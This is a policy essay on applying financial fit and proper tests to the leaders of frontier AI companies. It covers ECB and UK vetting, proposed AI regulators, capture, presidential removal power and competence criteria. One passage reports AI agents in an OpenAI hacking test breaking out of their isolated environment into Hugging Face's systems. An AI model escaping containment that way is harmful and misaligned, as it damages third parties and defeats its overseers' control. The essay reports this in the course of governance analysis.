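# Limits of applying financial fit and proper tests to the leaders of frontier AI companies

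## How fit and proper tests work in finance, and why apply them to AI

In a fit and proper test, a regulator or the company itself checks that a person is competent ("fit") and honest ("proper") enough to hold a senior post in the company or own a large stake in it. The test is best known from banking. A bank lends out its depositors' money and also borrows heavily, and many households and businesses depend on its credit, so bad management at one bank can hurt people who never chose to deal with it. Prudential supervisors, the public authorities that license financial firms and monitor their soundness, therefore want a say in who runs them.

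After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, investigators found bank directors who thought alike, deferred to management, gave the job too little time and knew too little. *Bank boards* (Hohl, Zamil and colleagues, 2020) recounts these findings in a survey of 19 jurisdictions for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. Standard-setters responded by tightening the rules.

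No comparable check covers the people who run frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The bank test looks like a ready-made template, but whether it suits them depends a good deal on how it works in practice.

### One director, from nomination to approval

Suppose a large euro area bank wants a retired insurance executive on its board. The European Central Bank (ECB) decides on the directors of the significant banks it supervises directly, of which there were 112 at the start of 2026. The ECB's *What is fit and proper supervision?* (2016) sets out the steps.

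The bank is mainly responsible for choosing suitable directors and making sure they stay suitable, so it needs its own selection process. Once it has chosen a candidate, it sends her file to the national supervisor, using the national form. National officials assess the file together with the ECB's authorisation division and the joint supervisory team that oversees the bank year-round. They may also interview her, though Hohl and colleagues found that supervisors who hold interviews mostly reserve them for key posts such as chief executive and chair.

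The officials apply five criteria from the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, including experience and reputation. For experience, they assess whether the candidate has the practical and theoretical knowledge and skills for that particular post and bank. A career in insurance provides some of these. For reputation, they check for convictions, administrative or tax irregularities, and pending legal proceedings, so an open case counts even before a court has ruled on it.

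The ECB treats conflicts of interest and independence of mind as one criterion, but they are different. A large personal debt to the bank could be a conflict. Independence of mind is closer to character. Hohl and colleagues describe it as the ability to challenge fellow directors and senior managers, and a person with no conflicts may still lack it. Time commitment mostly depends on how much time the candidate's other jobs take. Collective suitability concerns whether the board as a whole has the knowledge it needs and what the candidate would add, so a gap in her knowledge matters less if another board member fills it.

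The ECB can then approve her, refuse her, or approve her with recommendations, obligations or conditions. It might require her to take a course, give up an outside post, or report on a lawsuit as it proceeds. If it plans to refuse, she has a right to be heard first. Approval covers one post at one bank, so the process starts again if she moves to another bank.

Supervisors can also reassess a director in her current post. The ECB's *Fit and proper* (2026), a July notice, reminds banks that they must immediately report any new fact that may have a material effect on a director's suitability. Its examples include criminal or civil investigations, new directorships, a heavier workload and larger debts to the bank. A director can lose her seat if the problem is serious enough.

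In 2025 significant banks sent the ECB 1,672 fit and proper cases, about two-thirds of them for directors in supervisory rather than executive roles. The average case took 113 days. The ECB had concerns about at least one criterion in 40.85% of its assessments, most often time commitment, experience or conflicts of interest. Only 9.15% of its decisions came with added provisions, which included 27 conditions and 122 obligations.

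Outright failures are harder to count because the ECB keeps individual decisions private, and its account of the year's cases doesn't give the number of formal refusals. It does report that banks withdrew 30 applications, fewer than 2% of the cases it received, after it signalled a likely refusal. The ECB expects few refusals because banks know the criteria in advance. But a lenient examiner would also refuse few applications, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

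Pre-approval, the rule that a person may not take up a post until the regulator has agreed, is also not universal. In most euro-area countries the insurance executive would have to wait for approval, but in a significant number, according to the ECB's *Fit and proper for better governance*, she could start first and be assessed afterwards. All 19 jurisdictions in the Bank for International Settlements survey set criteria for directors, but three either have no power to approve candidates or do not require approval beforehand. A few others require it only for certain key directors, or only when the bank is in trouble. In February 2026 the European Banking Authority (2026) and its sister authority for securities markets opened a consultation on new guidelines that would make assessments within the EU more alike.

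### The British version

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), which began in 2016, also requires a regulator's approval before a firm appoints a senior manager. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) share the work. Most of what the regime adds to the fit and proper test applies after the appointment.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lets the regulator look up who was responsible when something goes wrong. Conduct rules set a minimum standard of behaviour for nearly everyone at the firm, and the firm must tell the regulator when it disciplines someone for a breach. The firm itself certifies, and recertifies every year, that employees below senior management who could still do significant harm are fit and proper. Employers also give each other references, so that a record of misconduct reaches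 the next firm that wants to hire the person.

On 22 April 2026 the government and both regulators announced that they would lighten these requirements. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets a target of halving the regulatory burden. The most interesting change for someone drafting AI rules is that firms would no longer need pre-approval for some senior posts, which the regulators would specify. The firm would instead assess the candidate itself and then notify the regulator of the appointment. The person would still be a senior manager with the same duties, and the regulators could still insist on pre-approval at a particular firm. Most respondents to the consultation supported this change. A minority warned that appointments would lose an outsider's objectivity, and that a group's headquarters might push an unsuitable person through.

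This change needs an act of Parliament, which the government promised in April "as soon as parliamentary time allows". The same goes for its plans to take the certification regime out of statute, repeal the detailed requirements on statements of responsibilities and on reporting breaches, and let firms apply for conditional or time-limited approvals. Regulators seldom impose conditions at present because doing so triggers a formal warning notice, which carries a stigma.

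The regulators used their existing powers to make smaller changes at once. According to the FCA (2026), firms now have 12 weeks to submit an application after an unexpected vacancy, criminal record checks stay valid for longer, and removing overlapping certificates cuts the number of certification roles by around 15%. By then the FCA was settling 94.7% of applications within two months and the PRA 98%, so slow decisions were not much of a problem.

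The British authorities are scaling back the regime that a drafter of AI rules might copy, although they plan to keep pre-approval for the most critical posts and personal accountability for all senior managers. In the consultation, several financial firms said that the accountability rules deter candidates from abroad, particularly from the United States. That complaint is relevant to AI because most of the industry's leading firms are American.

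### What the test leans on

In both systems, vetting individuals is a small part of bank licensing and supervision. A refusal has force because a bank needs a licence to operate, and the authority that rejects a director also has power over the bank. Supervision is also continuous, so the team that reads a candidate's file already knows the bank and will hear about it if a lawsuit emerges two years later. A body that met only to vet appointments would have neither that power nor that ongoing knowledge.

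Checks on reputation need records, and finance has plenty, such as criminal and tax records, regulators' own files and references from earlier employers. These records are harder to obtain and compare across borders. British firms complained about slow references and criminal record checks from other countries, and the ECB points out that the same conduct can be a crime in one member state and an administrative matter in another.

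The test also needs some agreement about what the job is. Hohl and colleagues report that fitness is harder to assess than propriety, and they were studying banking, where all 19 jurisdictions could include practical banking experience in the standard and expect people to know roughly what it meant. Nobody has settled what the equivalent would be for the head of a company that trains frontier models.

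### The case for borrowing it

The case for applying the tests to AI anyway starts with how few people are involved. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) names three men as racing hardest to build superhuman AI: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. All three have called in writing for regulation of frontier AI. People in their position can release a system they know to be risky, underfund a safety team, ignore its warnings or hide a problem from regulators. Tsetis (2026) gives these as examples of conduct that should have personal consequences in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*. Tests on a finished model would reveal little about such conduct.

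In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in detail for regulating the developer instead of the model. They object to laws that apply to a model once its training has used more than a set amount of computation. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set that threshold at 10^26 operations. In the same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that does better when it spends more computation on each answer, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A threshold also requires rules on what to count, such as whether to include failed training runs or the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

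Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies rather than models, because companies change more slowly. Their illustrative threshold is $1 billion a year in spending on frontier AI research and development. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, few enough that a regulator could know each one and easily spot a firm that split itself up to avoid the threshold.

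Finance is one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's main precedents. American law often regulates the firm where products change quickly, as in banking and insurance, and the product where they do not, as with medicines. A drug does not usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it ships, but a bank's products can become more dangerous if its internal processes fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's products. They also describe dangers that rules about models would miss. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal safeguards against both.

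That last case comes close to being about company leaders, since they are the ones with the power to do it. But Ball and Ramakrishnan endorse only some form of compulsory transparency and take no position on anything stricter. They mention security clearances for staff, as at nuclear plants, and a chief risk officer who reports to the board, but only as possibilities. They also concede that rules for the largest developers may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to firms behind the frontier. A test for those developers' leaders would have the same gap.

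Anyone who wants a fit and proper test must therefore also assume that a developer's safety depends enough on the character and competence of a few individuals for screening them to matter. This premise, which the Carnegie paper does not supply, looks plausible for a company controlled by one founder but weaker where competition would push any successor towards the same decisions.

### What people have proposed so far

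Current calls for personal accountability mostly concern what happens after something goes wrong. Tsetis, who invests in Anthropic and xAI among others, wants executives to face personal legal liability, but leaves open whether it should be civil or criminal. In late September 2026, leaders of several of the biggest AI companies signed an accord at the White House that promised internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety. Tsetis welcomes the accord but thinks it is insufficient because it is voluntary. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, says AI executives could already be liable under existing law, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI CEOs Can Already Face Legal Liability for Dangerous or 'Unvetted' Systems* (2026). The threat of liability may well make executives more careful, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop an appointment.

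Other proposals borrow parts of financial regulation. Anthropic has suggested a legal framework in which each covered developer would name a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for its plan to manage catastrophic risks. This resembles an entry in a British statement of responsibilities, but the clause does not require anyone to approve the officer. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) goes further, proposing an industry body modelled on FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under government supervision. The safety officers who sign off on a developer's evaluations could need a licence from the AI body, though the paper does not suggest this for chief executives. Unlike an ECB approval, the licence would move with its holder from firm to firm.

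The closest proposal to a test for the leaders themselves is in a short article, *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"* (2023), by Michael Watkins, a professor at the business school IMD. He wrote it just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated Altman. Watkins compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and notes that the US military screens the people who control such weapons. He includes a questionnaire of 40 statements under eight headings, among them poor impulse control, lack of empathy, substance use and psychotic disorders. He says that it is "not an actual instrument" and that trained psychologists carry out the real assessments. Under his proposal, leaders found to be making "dark decisions" would lose the right to work at AI firms.

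Watkins does not say who would run the test, what score would pass, or how a candidate could appeal. His questionnaire covers temperament and mental health, whereas the ECB assesses bank candidates mainly on their record, expertise, outside ties and time available for the role. One of his statements is about panic attacks in the past year, and none of the ECB's five criteria covers anything similar.

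The bank test is so far only an analogy for how the heads of AI companies might be vetted. Nobody appears to have drafted a law that would apply it to them and specify which posts it covers, who decides and by what standard.

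## Who would run the test: the missing supervisor, capture and political misuse

No authority in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom has all the powers over frontier AI developers that a bank supervisor has over banks, though several have some of them.

### What authorities can do in December 2026

California has gone furthest among the American states whose laws are in force. Its law SB 53 applies to developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations, with stricter duties for those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), these large developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, and send the state regular summaries of the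 risks from models they use internally. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. The law doesn't require a licence, provide for resident inspectors, or give anyone the power to reject or remove an executive.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. The act's oversight office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and screens the people who want to run them. The department therefore has experience with fit and proper tests, but the act doesn't require it to apply one to AI executives.

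The EU has stronger powers over the product. Its AI Act covers any developer that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, have it restricted or recalled, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This comes closer to inspection than anything in American law, but a developer needs no licence to operate. Developers that sign the accompanying Code of Practice must also assign responsibility within the company, up to board level, for serious risks. No official has to approve the people named, just as none would have to approve the officer in Anthropic's proposal.

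Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release with developers' agreement. The government set it up without statutory powers, so it can't license a developer, insist on entry or remove anyone. Britain has perhaps the most elaborate system of any country for vetting financial managers, but it has no equivalent power over AI companies.

The federal government relies on voluntary promises and on powers that Congress created for other purposes. In September, AI leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House that was described as "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). They promised board oversight, but nobody outside the companies has assessed the directors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force, a White House body, has since told frontier developers to hire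 external safety auditors by 31 December.

General law does reach individuals in a few cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can ask a federal judge to bar a person who has committed securities fraud from running a public company, if the judge finds the person unfit. It sought such a bar against Elon Musk in 2018, over his tweets about taking Tesla private. He settled, gave up the chairmanship and stayed on as chief executive. British courts can disqualify unfit directors for up to 15 years. A company that wants a US facility clearance for classified work must have its most senior manager cleared, but a manager who is refused can keep the job if the company forgoes the work. These powers apply to AI executives as they do to anyone else, and none of them involves assessing whether a person should be in charge of a frontier model.

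### The regulators on offer

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published the best-known proposal on 14 July 2026. It calls for a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes participation as voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Industry would supply the money and the computing power.

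Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) relays that the new body would report to the SEC. By September the law professor Stavros Gadinis was describing a version that would report to a Treasury official (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). The two versions are quite different, since the SEC is a commission with its own staff and a long record of supervising FINRA.

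John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has been working with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block the release of an unsafe model. The developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026) reported these terms from an unpublished draft. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

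None of the three existed in law by early December. The bills Hashim and colleagues now regard as serious are three others, SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER. Each would put a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model is released.

All of these would judge models. The Thune draft places a duty of care on the firm, but the sanction reported so far is a blocked release. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, comes closest to proposing a bank supervisor. It would have a standing government team examine each large developer's safety practices, modeled on the Federal Reserve's teams at the biggest banks. Each developer would also name an officer responsible for its safety framework, but the blueprint doesn't provide for anyone to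 approve that officer or the chief executive.

The omission is odd in the two plans modelled on FINRA, because FINRA itself vets individuals. Brokers must register with it and pass its exams, and a recent felony conviction normally keeps them out. Published accounts of the Hassabis and Treasury plans describe a body funded like FINRA and, like FINRA, placed under a federal agency, but they don't mention licensing individuals. Thomas's FINRA proposal includes licensing, but only for safety officers.

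### How the companies could capture it

If one of these bodies did get the job of vetting chief executives, it would have to avoid regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Even without bribes, capture can happen because the regulator depends on the firms for things it can't easily get elsewhere.

Expertise is the hardest of these to replace. To judge whether someone is competent to run a frontier developer, an examiner needs to know what the job involves, and most people who know have worked at one of a handful of companies. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom were senior AI officials in government, say that the expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. Examiners would often be judging former colleagues and might hope to work for them again at a much higher salary. Bank supervisors also move between government and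 the industry they oversee, but that industry has hundreds of banks.

Money is easier to deal with, and what matters is whether the firm can withdraw it. The ECB charges the banks it supervises an annual fee, which they can't withhold if they dislike a decision. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding with that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. They would put multiyear funding and access to models in one agreement so that a developer couldn't quietly pull out of either, and they would keep industry money out of standard-setting altogether.

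Whoever runs the test could also use it to keep people out. Firms that help write the entry rules may favour rules they already meet, such as a demand for experience that only they can provide. A test of individuals would make this unusually direct, because a panel drawn from the industry would decide who may lead its rivals. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk all praised Hassabis's plan in public, according to 杨's report for a Chinese financial news site, *美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*. Their praise is weak evidence of capture, since they may have wanted a body they could steer, or just one more predictable than the government they were then dealing with.

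There is better evidence on what happens when developers set their own rules. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that in the past two years all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises, with no external standard to stop them. ARI wants developers' expertise to inform the rules but would not let developers write them.

Defenders of the FINRA model reply that the SEC approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its disciplinary decisions and can remove its officers, and that public governors outnumber industry governors on its board. These are real checks that a body set up by the AI companies alone would lack, but they have still failed badly. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor. The SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints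 about him over 16 years and never uncovered the fraud. Nguyen and colleagues also warn of "composition drift", in which public governors acquire interests of their own and the board's attention moves away from the public's priorities.

The SEC understood brokerage, but it has no comparable knowledge of frontier AI, and 杨 reports that its role in supervising the companies was still undecided in July. A public overseer that can't redo the private body's work has to trust that body's account of it. This weakens the reply and supports the narrower claim in Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026) that self-regulatory bodies can play a limited role but can't replace public oversight. ARI proposes that the government permanently carry out some of the examinations itself, even if good private examiners emerge, so that its staff remain able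 to do them.

Gadinis takes a different remedy from accounting. The international body that wrote accounting standards was a professional club from 1973 until the SEC refused to recognise its rules. In 2001 the board members of its successor became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and began drawing salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto board appointments, but it has no other power over the board. A similar design could protect a vetting panel from the influence of AI companies, though accountants took nearly thirty years to arrive at it and it depends on trustworthy regulators.

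### A regulator the President can dismiss

A regulator that is independent of the companies might still serve the government of the day. The US government has already used considerable discretion over AI models. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI also made major changes to a new model before release at the government's request. Both companies protested that the action was disproportionate to the risk. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme with unspecified criteria.

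The officials acted on what the models could do and did not have to decide whether Dario Amodei was fit to run Anthropic. But their action shows that the government can halt a leading developer's main product without first publishing a standard. A law that let the same officials rule on "fitness" would give them similar discretion over who leads these companies.

Congress's standard answer to that worry used to be giving the power to a commission whose members the President could dismiss only for cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court largely removed that option. Trump had fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without alleging the "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance" that the statute required. The Court held by six votes to three that the statute was unconstitutional. It reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive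 power to the President alone, who must therefore be able to remove at will the subordinates who exercise it.

The majority counted three of the FTC's activities as executive: writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house, and suing in federal court. An agency that vetted AI leaders would certainly decide cases in-house and would probably do all three. Gadinis concludes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. The majority did not go quite that far. It left open whether some offices carry no executive power at all, and it said that its reasoning should not be read to decide the Federal Reserve's case. Neither reservation gives much protection from White House control to an AI regulator with the power to refuse an appointment.

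The ruling also affects the American version of the bank test. Federal bank supervisors can object to new directors and senior executives at newly chartered or troubled banks, and can ban people from the industry for misconduct. The President could already dismiss the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks. *Slaughter* leaves Congress little ground for protecting the directors of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another supervisor, from dismissal. The Federal Reserve may keep its protection, but the passage that leaves this open refers to its history in monetary policy and doesn't mention its work as a supervisor. In a separate, narrower ruling the same day, the Court found that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve governor argue her case before Trump fired her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

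The Court's view has some merit. If a President's appointee abuses the power to vet, voters know whom to blame, whereas an independent commission may answer to nobody, or to the members of Congress who control its budget. A removable official also does not necessarily vet people by party. Comptrollers have served under Presidents of both parties for more than 160 years, and the office has not become known for doing so. But a President rarely cares who runs any one of the thousands of American banks. He is more likely to care who runs a frontier AI developer, because there are only a few and their leaders argue publicly with the President about policy. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) quotes a post in which the President wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" President.

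A private body modeled on FINRA would have the same problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't hold such power unsupervised. A public agency would therefore have to make the final decision, and after *Slaughter* the President can probably dismiss the officials who make it. States have more room to act because the ruling concerns only federal officers. New York could in principle vet AI executives without White House influence, but its governor would have that influence instead, and the Thune draft would override state AI laws.

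### When officials judge character

The United States has some experience of what can go wrong. In December 1953, the Atomic Energy Commission suspended the security clearance of one of its consultants, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Most of the charges concerned left-wing friends and associations that officials had known about when they cleared him in 1947. One concerned a policy disagreement, his opposition to building the hydrogen bomb.

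A three-member board heard J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance case in the spring of 1954. It found him loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four votes to one, citing "fundamental defects" in his character. Its decision came one day before his contract was due to expire.

On paper, Oppenheimer had nearly every protection a reformer might ask for: written charges, lawyers, witnesses, a panel, reasons for the decision and a second decision by a different body. But the commission chose the panel, and the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was an old opponent of his. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed on what it learned. His lawyers had no security clearance, so they couldn't see some of the evidence. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary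 vacated the decision because the process had been flawed.

Bodies that license lawyers ran into the same difficulty, even though the jobs were peacetime ones that involved no secrets. In 1954 New Mexico's bar examiners refused to let Rudolph Schware take the bar exam because of old arrests, his use of false names and his membership of the Communist Party before 1941. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), holding that a state may demand good character but that any requirement must have "a rational connection with the applicant's fitness or capacity to practice law". It found that his past did not show he would make a bad lawyer fifteen years later, because the arrests had led to no convictions, he had used the names to get work and organise unions at a time of prejudice against Jews, and the party had been lawful when he was a member.

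Raphael Konigsberg's case is less reassuring. California's bar committee turned him down after he refused to answer questions about Communist membership. The Supreme Court sided with him on the same day it decided Schware, and called "good moral character" an "unusually ambiguous" phrase that reflects the prejudices of whoever defines it. The committee then asked the questions again, and when he still refused to answer, it rejected him for obstructing its inquiry. In 1961 the Court upheld the rejection by five votes to four. The committee could therefore exclude him without proving anything about his character, by asking a political question and treating his silence as a failure to cooperate.

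### Which safeguards would help

For AI leaders, *Schware* suggests a list of written grounds, each tied to the job. The list would include lying to a regulator about a safety test or hiding an incident, but not political donations, hostility to an administration's policy or opinions about how dangerous AI is. *Konigsberg* suggests that the law should limit the questions as well as the grounds. Narrow grounds would miss much of what people fear in an AI leader, such as recklessness or excessive ambition, because it isn't on any record. Adding "judgement" or "values" to the list would cover those traits, but it would also have covered Oppenheimer's views on the hydrogen bomb.

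Reasons are useful mainly to someone who can overturn the decision. An appeal has to be quick enough to matter and go to someone who can decide the question afresh. Schware waited more than three years, which is longer than some frontier developers have existed. When the British regulators refuse to approve a senior manager, the tribunal that hears the appeal can send the case back to them but can't itself approve the person.

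ARI's rule for emergency orders against developers could be adapted for people. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, so the developer wouldn't have to sue. The court would uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under a version for executives, officials could seek someone's removal but a judge would decide, much as with the SEC's bars on company directors. This would also avoid part of the problem in *Slaughter*, since the President can't dismiss federal judges. An independent panel of experts could advise the judge, provided the agency bringing the case didn't choose its members. Companies could instead test their own leaders, as English health trusts test their directors. That would keep politicians out, but a board might have to fail the founder who picked its members.

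However, courts can't review a refusal if the applicant withdraws before it is issued. No judge saw the applications that banks withdrew after the ECB signalled a likely refusal. An AI developer that needed the government's goodwill for its next model would have even more reason to drop a candidate after a discouraging phone call. Pre-approval is therefore more open to political misuse than a power to remove someone through the courts.

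## Whom to test and for what: competence, controlling owners and foreign developers

Even an examiner protected from pressure by the companies and the President would need to know what to examine. The ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (December 2021) sets this out for banks in some detail. A chief executive normally has enough experience after ten years of recent practical work in banking or financial services, a significant part of it in senior management. Other executive directors need five years at senior level, and ordinary non-executive directors need three. "Recent" means no more than two years old. The ECB was still referring banks to the guide in July 2026.

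The ten years are a presumption rather than a minimum. If a candidate falls short, the ECB looks more closely, and the bank can argue that training, the rest of the board or rare expertise makes up for it. Work in related businesses counts, so nobody needs ten years as head of a bank. The guide creates no legal obligations of its own, as the ECB (2026) stressed in June about all its supervisory guidance.

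### Ten years of what?

Suppose a drafter kept the ten-year requirement but asked for experience of running an AI developer. OpenAI's *Our structure* dates the organisation's founding to 2015, but Sam Altman became its chief executive only in 2019.

| Leader | Organisation and starting year | Years in charge by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | DeepMind, 2010 (part of Google since 2014) | 16 |
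| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta, 2004 (AI research lab since 2013) | 22, or about 13 since the lab opened |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI, 2015 | 7 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic, 2021 | 5 |
| Elon Musk | xAI, 2023 (now part of SpaceX) | 3 |

Only Hassabis clearly passes. Zuckerberg passes if the years since Meta opened its lab count. Altman would have to wait until 2029, Amodei until 2031 and Musk until 2033.

Stricter wording would exclude everyone, because nobody has ten years' experience building systems like the current ones. OpenAI released GPT-3, an early example of today's very large language models, in 2020. Looser wording, closer to what the ECB asks of bankers, would count any work in AI that included enough senior management. Amodei would then pass, because he worked on AI at Baidu, Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. So would Altman, who helped lead OpenAI from the start.

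But neither man would have met even the looser standard when he took the job. Amodei had about six years in AI when Anthropic began, and Altman had a little over three when he became chief executive. A ten-year rule at that time would have favoured Google over Anthropic and OpenAI, which now compete with it, and would put the next start-up at the same disadvantage.

The two-year limit would discount the experience of people who left a lab for government or a university, even though they are among the few who understand the work without depending on the companies for a living.

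The second stage of the ECB's assessment is the best answer to these objections. At a bank with a specialised business, the ECB treats experience in that speciality as relevant, and an AI regulator could likewise accept a founder with an unusual record. The drawback is that the regulator would need discretion, and Oppenheimer's examiners had too much of it.

### What a competent leader would know

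Years of service are only a rough guide to knowledge. The ECB also lists seven subjects that every bank director must understand, including accounting, regulation and risk management. Anyone drafting a test for AI leaders would have to choose between kinds of competence that one person seldom has together.

A competence test could assess technical research, which is fairly easy to check through publications and prizes. Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, would do well. Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg did not reach their positions through research. But a research record mostly shows that someone can make models more capable, which is a different skill from recognising when one is too dangerous to release.

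Experience of running a large organisation is also easy to check, and it would reverse the ranking, with Zuckerberg and Musk near the top. It matters somewhat for safety, because a company of thousands needs a leader who can make sure warnings reach the right people, but it is little evidence of whether that leader would understand the warnings.

Safety engineering looks more relevant. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power learn to list the ways a system can fail and to build several safeguards against each, and they can draw on decades of recorded accidents. An AI developer relies mostly on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can or will do. These can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a negative result may only mean that the testers didn't know how to draw it out.

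Competence in risk management is also hard to test at AI companies. An examiner can assess a bank's chief risk officer by comparing her forecasts with the loan losses that followed. AI catastrophes have no such loss record, so an examiner could not tell a manager who took a terrible gamble and got lucky from a careful one.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows how hard the judgement would be. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, reconstructs the events from public documents. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test of hacking ability, and advised that stopping the test "was not required". In July the agents broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's own framework for deciding when a model is safe contained no safeguards for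 its highest level of capability, and the company later placed its Astra model at that level for hacking. The advice of 27 June looks bad in hindsight, but an examiner interviewing the company's managers in early June would have had no agreed standard to judge them by.

### Spreading the knowledge across a board

Collective suitability is a partial answer, because it doesn't require one person to know everything. The ECB wants enough directors with knowledge in each area to allow real discussion and challenge, and it encourages banks to record each director's knowledge in a matrix. By that standard, one safety expert on an AI company's board would not be enough.

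OpenAI's recent appointments look like an attempt to fill such a matrix. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, added the heads of two financial firms, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both its own board and the company's. It later added Paul Christiano, who until 2021 led research at OpenAI on aligning AI systems with human interests. But Christiano and Zico Kolter, an AI professor who chairs the safety committee, vote only on the Foundation's board and attend the company's as observers. If an examiner assessed only the company's board, it would look much weaker on AI.

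Expertise can also bring conflicts of interest. Christiano is a senior adviser at the US government centre that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation reports that he will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and from anything involving OpenAI. Not For Private Gain points out that the companies run by Vélez and Vince are both significant OpenAI customers.

A well-balanced board can still defer to a founder, especially if he chose its members or can replace them.

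### Why bank law also vets owners

For that reason bank supervisors look beyond managers to controllers, the people or bodies whose shares, votes or appointment rights give them power over a company even if they hold no post there. Anyone who wants 10% of an EU bank's capital or votes, or a smaller stake that brings significant influence, must notify the supervisor first. The supervisor then assesses the buyer's reputation and finances, the people the buyer would put in charge, whether the bank could still meet its obligations, and any suspicion of money laundering. It can oppose the purchase, and if the buyer goes ahead anyway, the law provides for suspending or cancelling the buyer's votes. British regulators can freeze a controller's votes and ask a court to order a sale. American law treats 25% of the votes, or the power to elect most of the directors, as control, and supervisors can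 presume control at lower levels.

The check works only if the supervisor knows who the owner is. In the 1980s the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) secretly took over a Washington banking group through front men, after the Federal Reserve had received assurances that it would not.

### Who can remove the leaders now

In American companies the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so control depends mainly on who picks the board. At the leading AI developers, ordinary shareholders seldom do.

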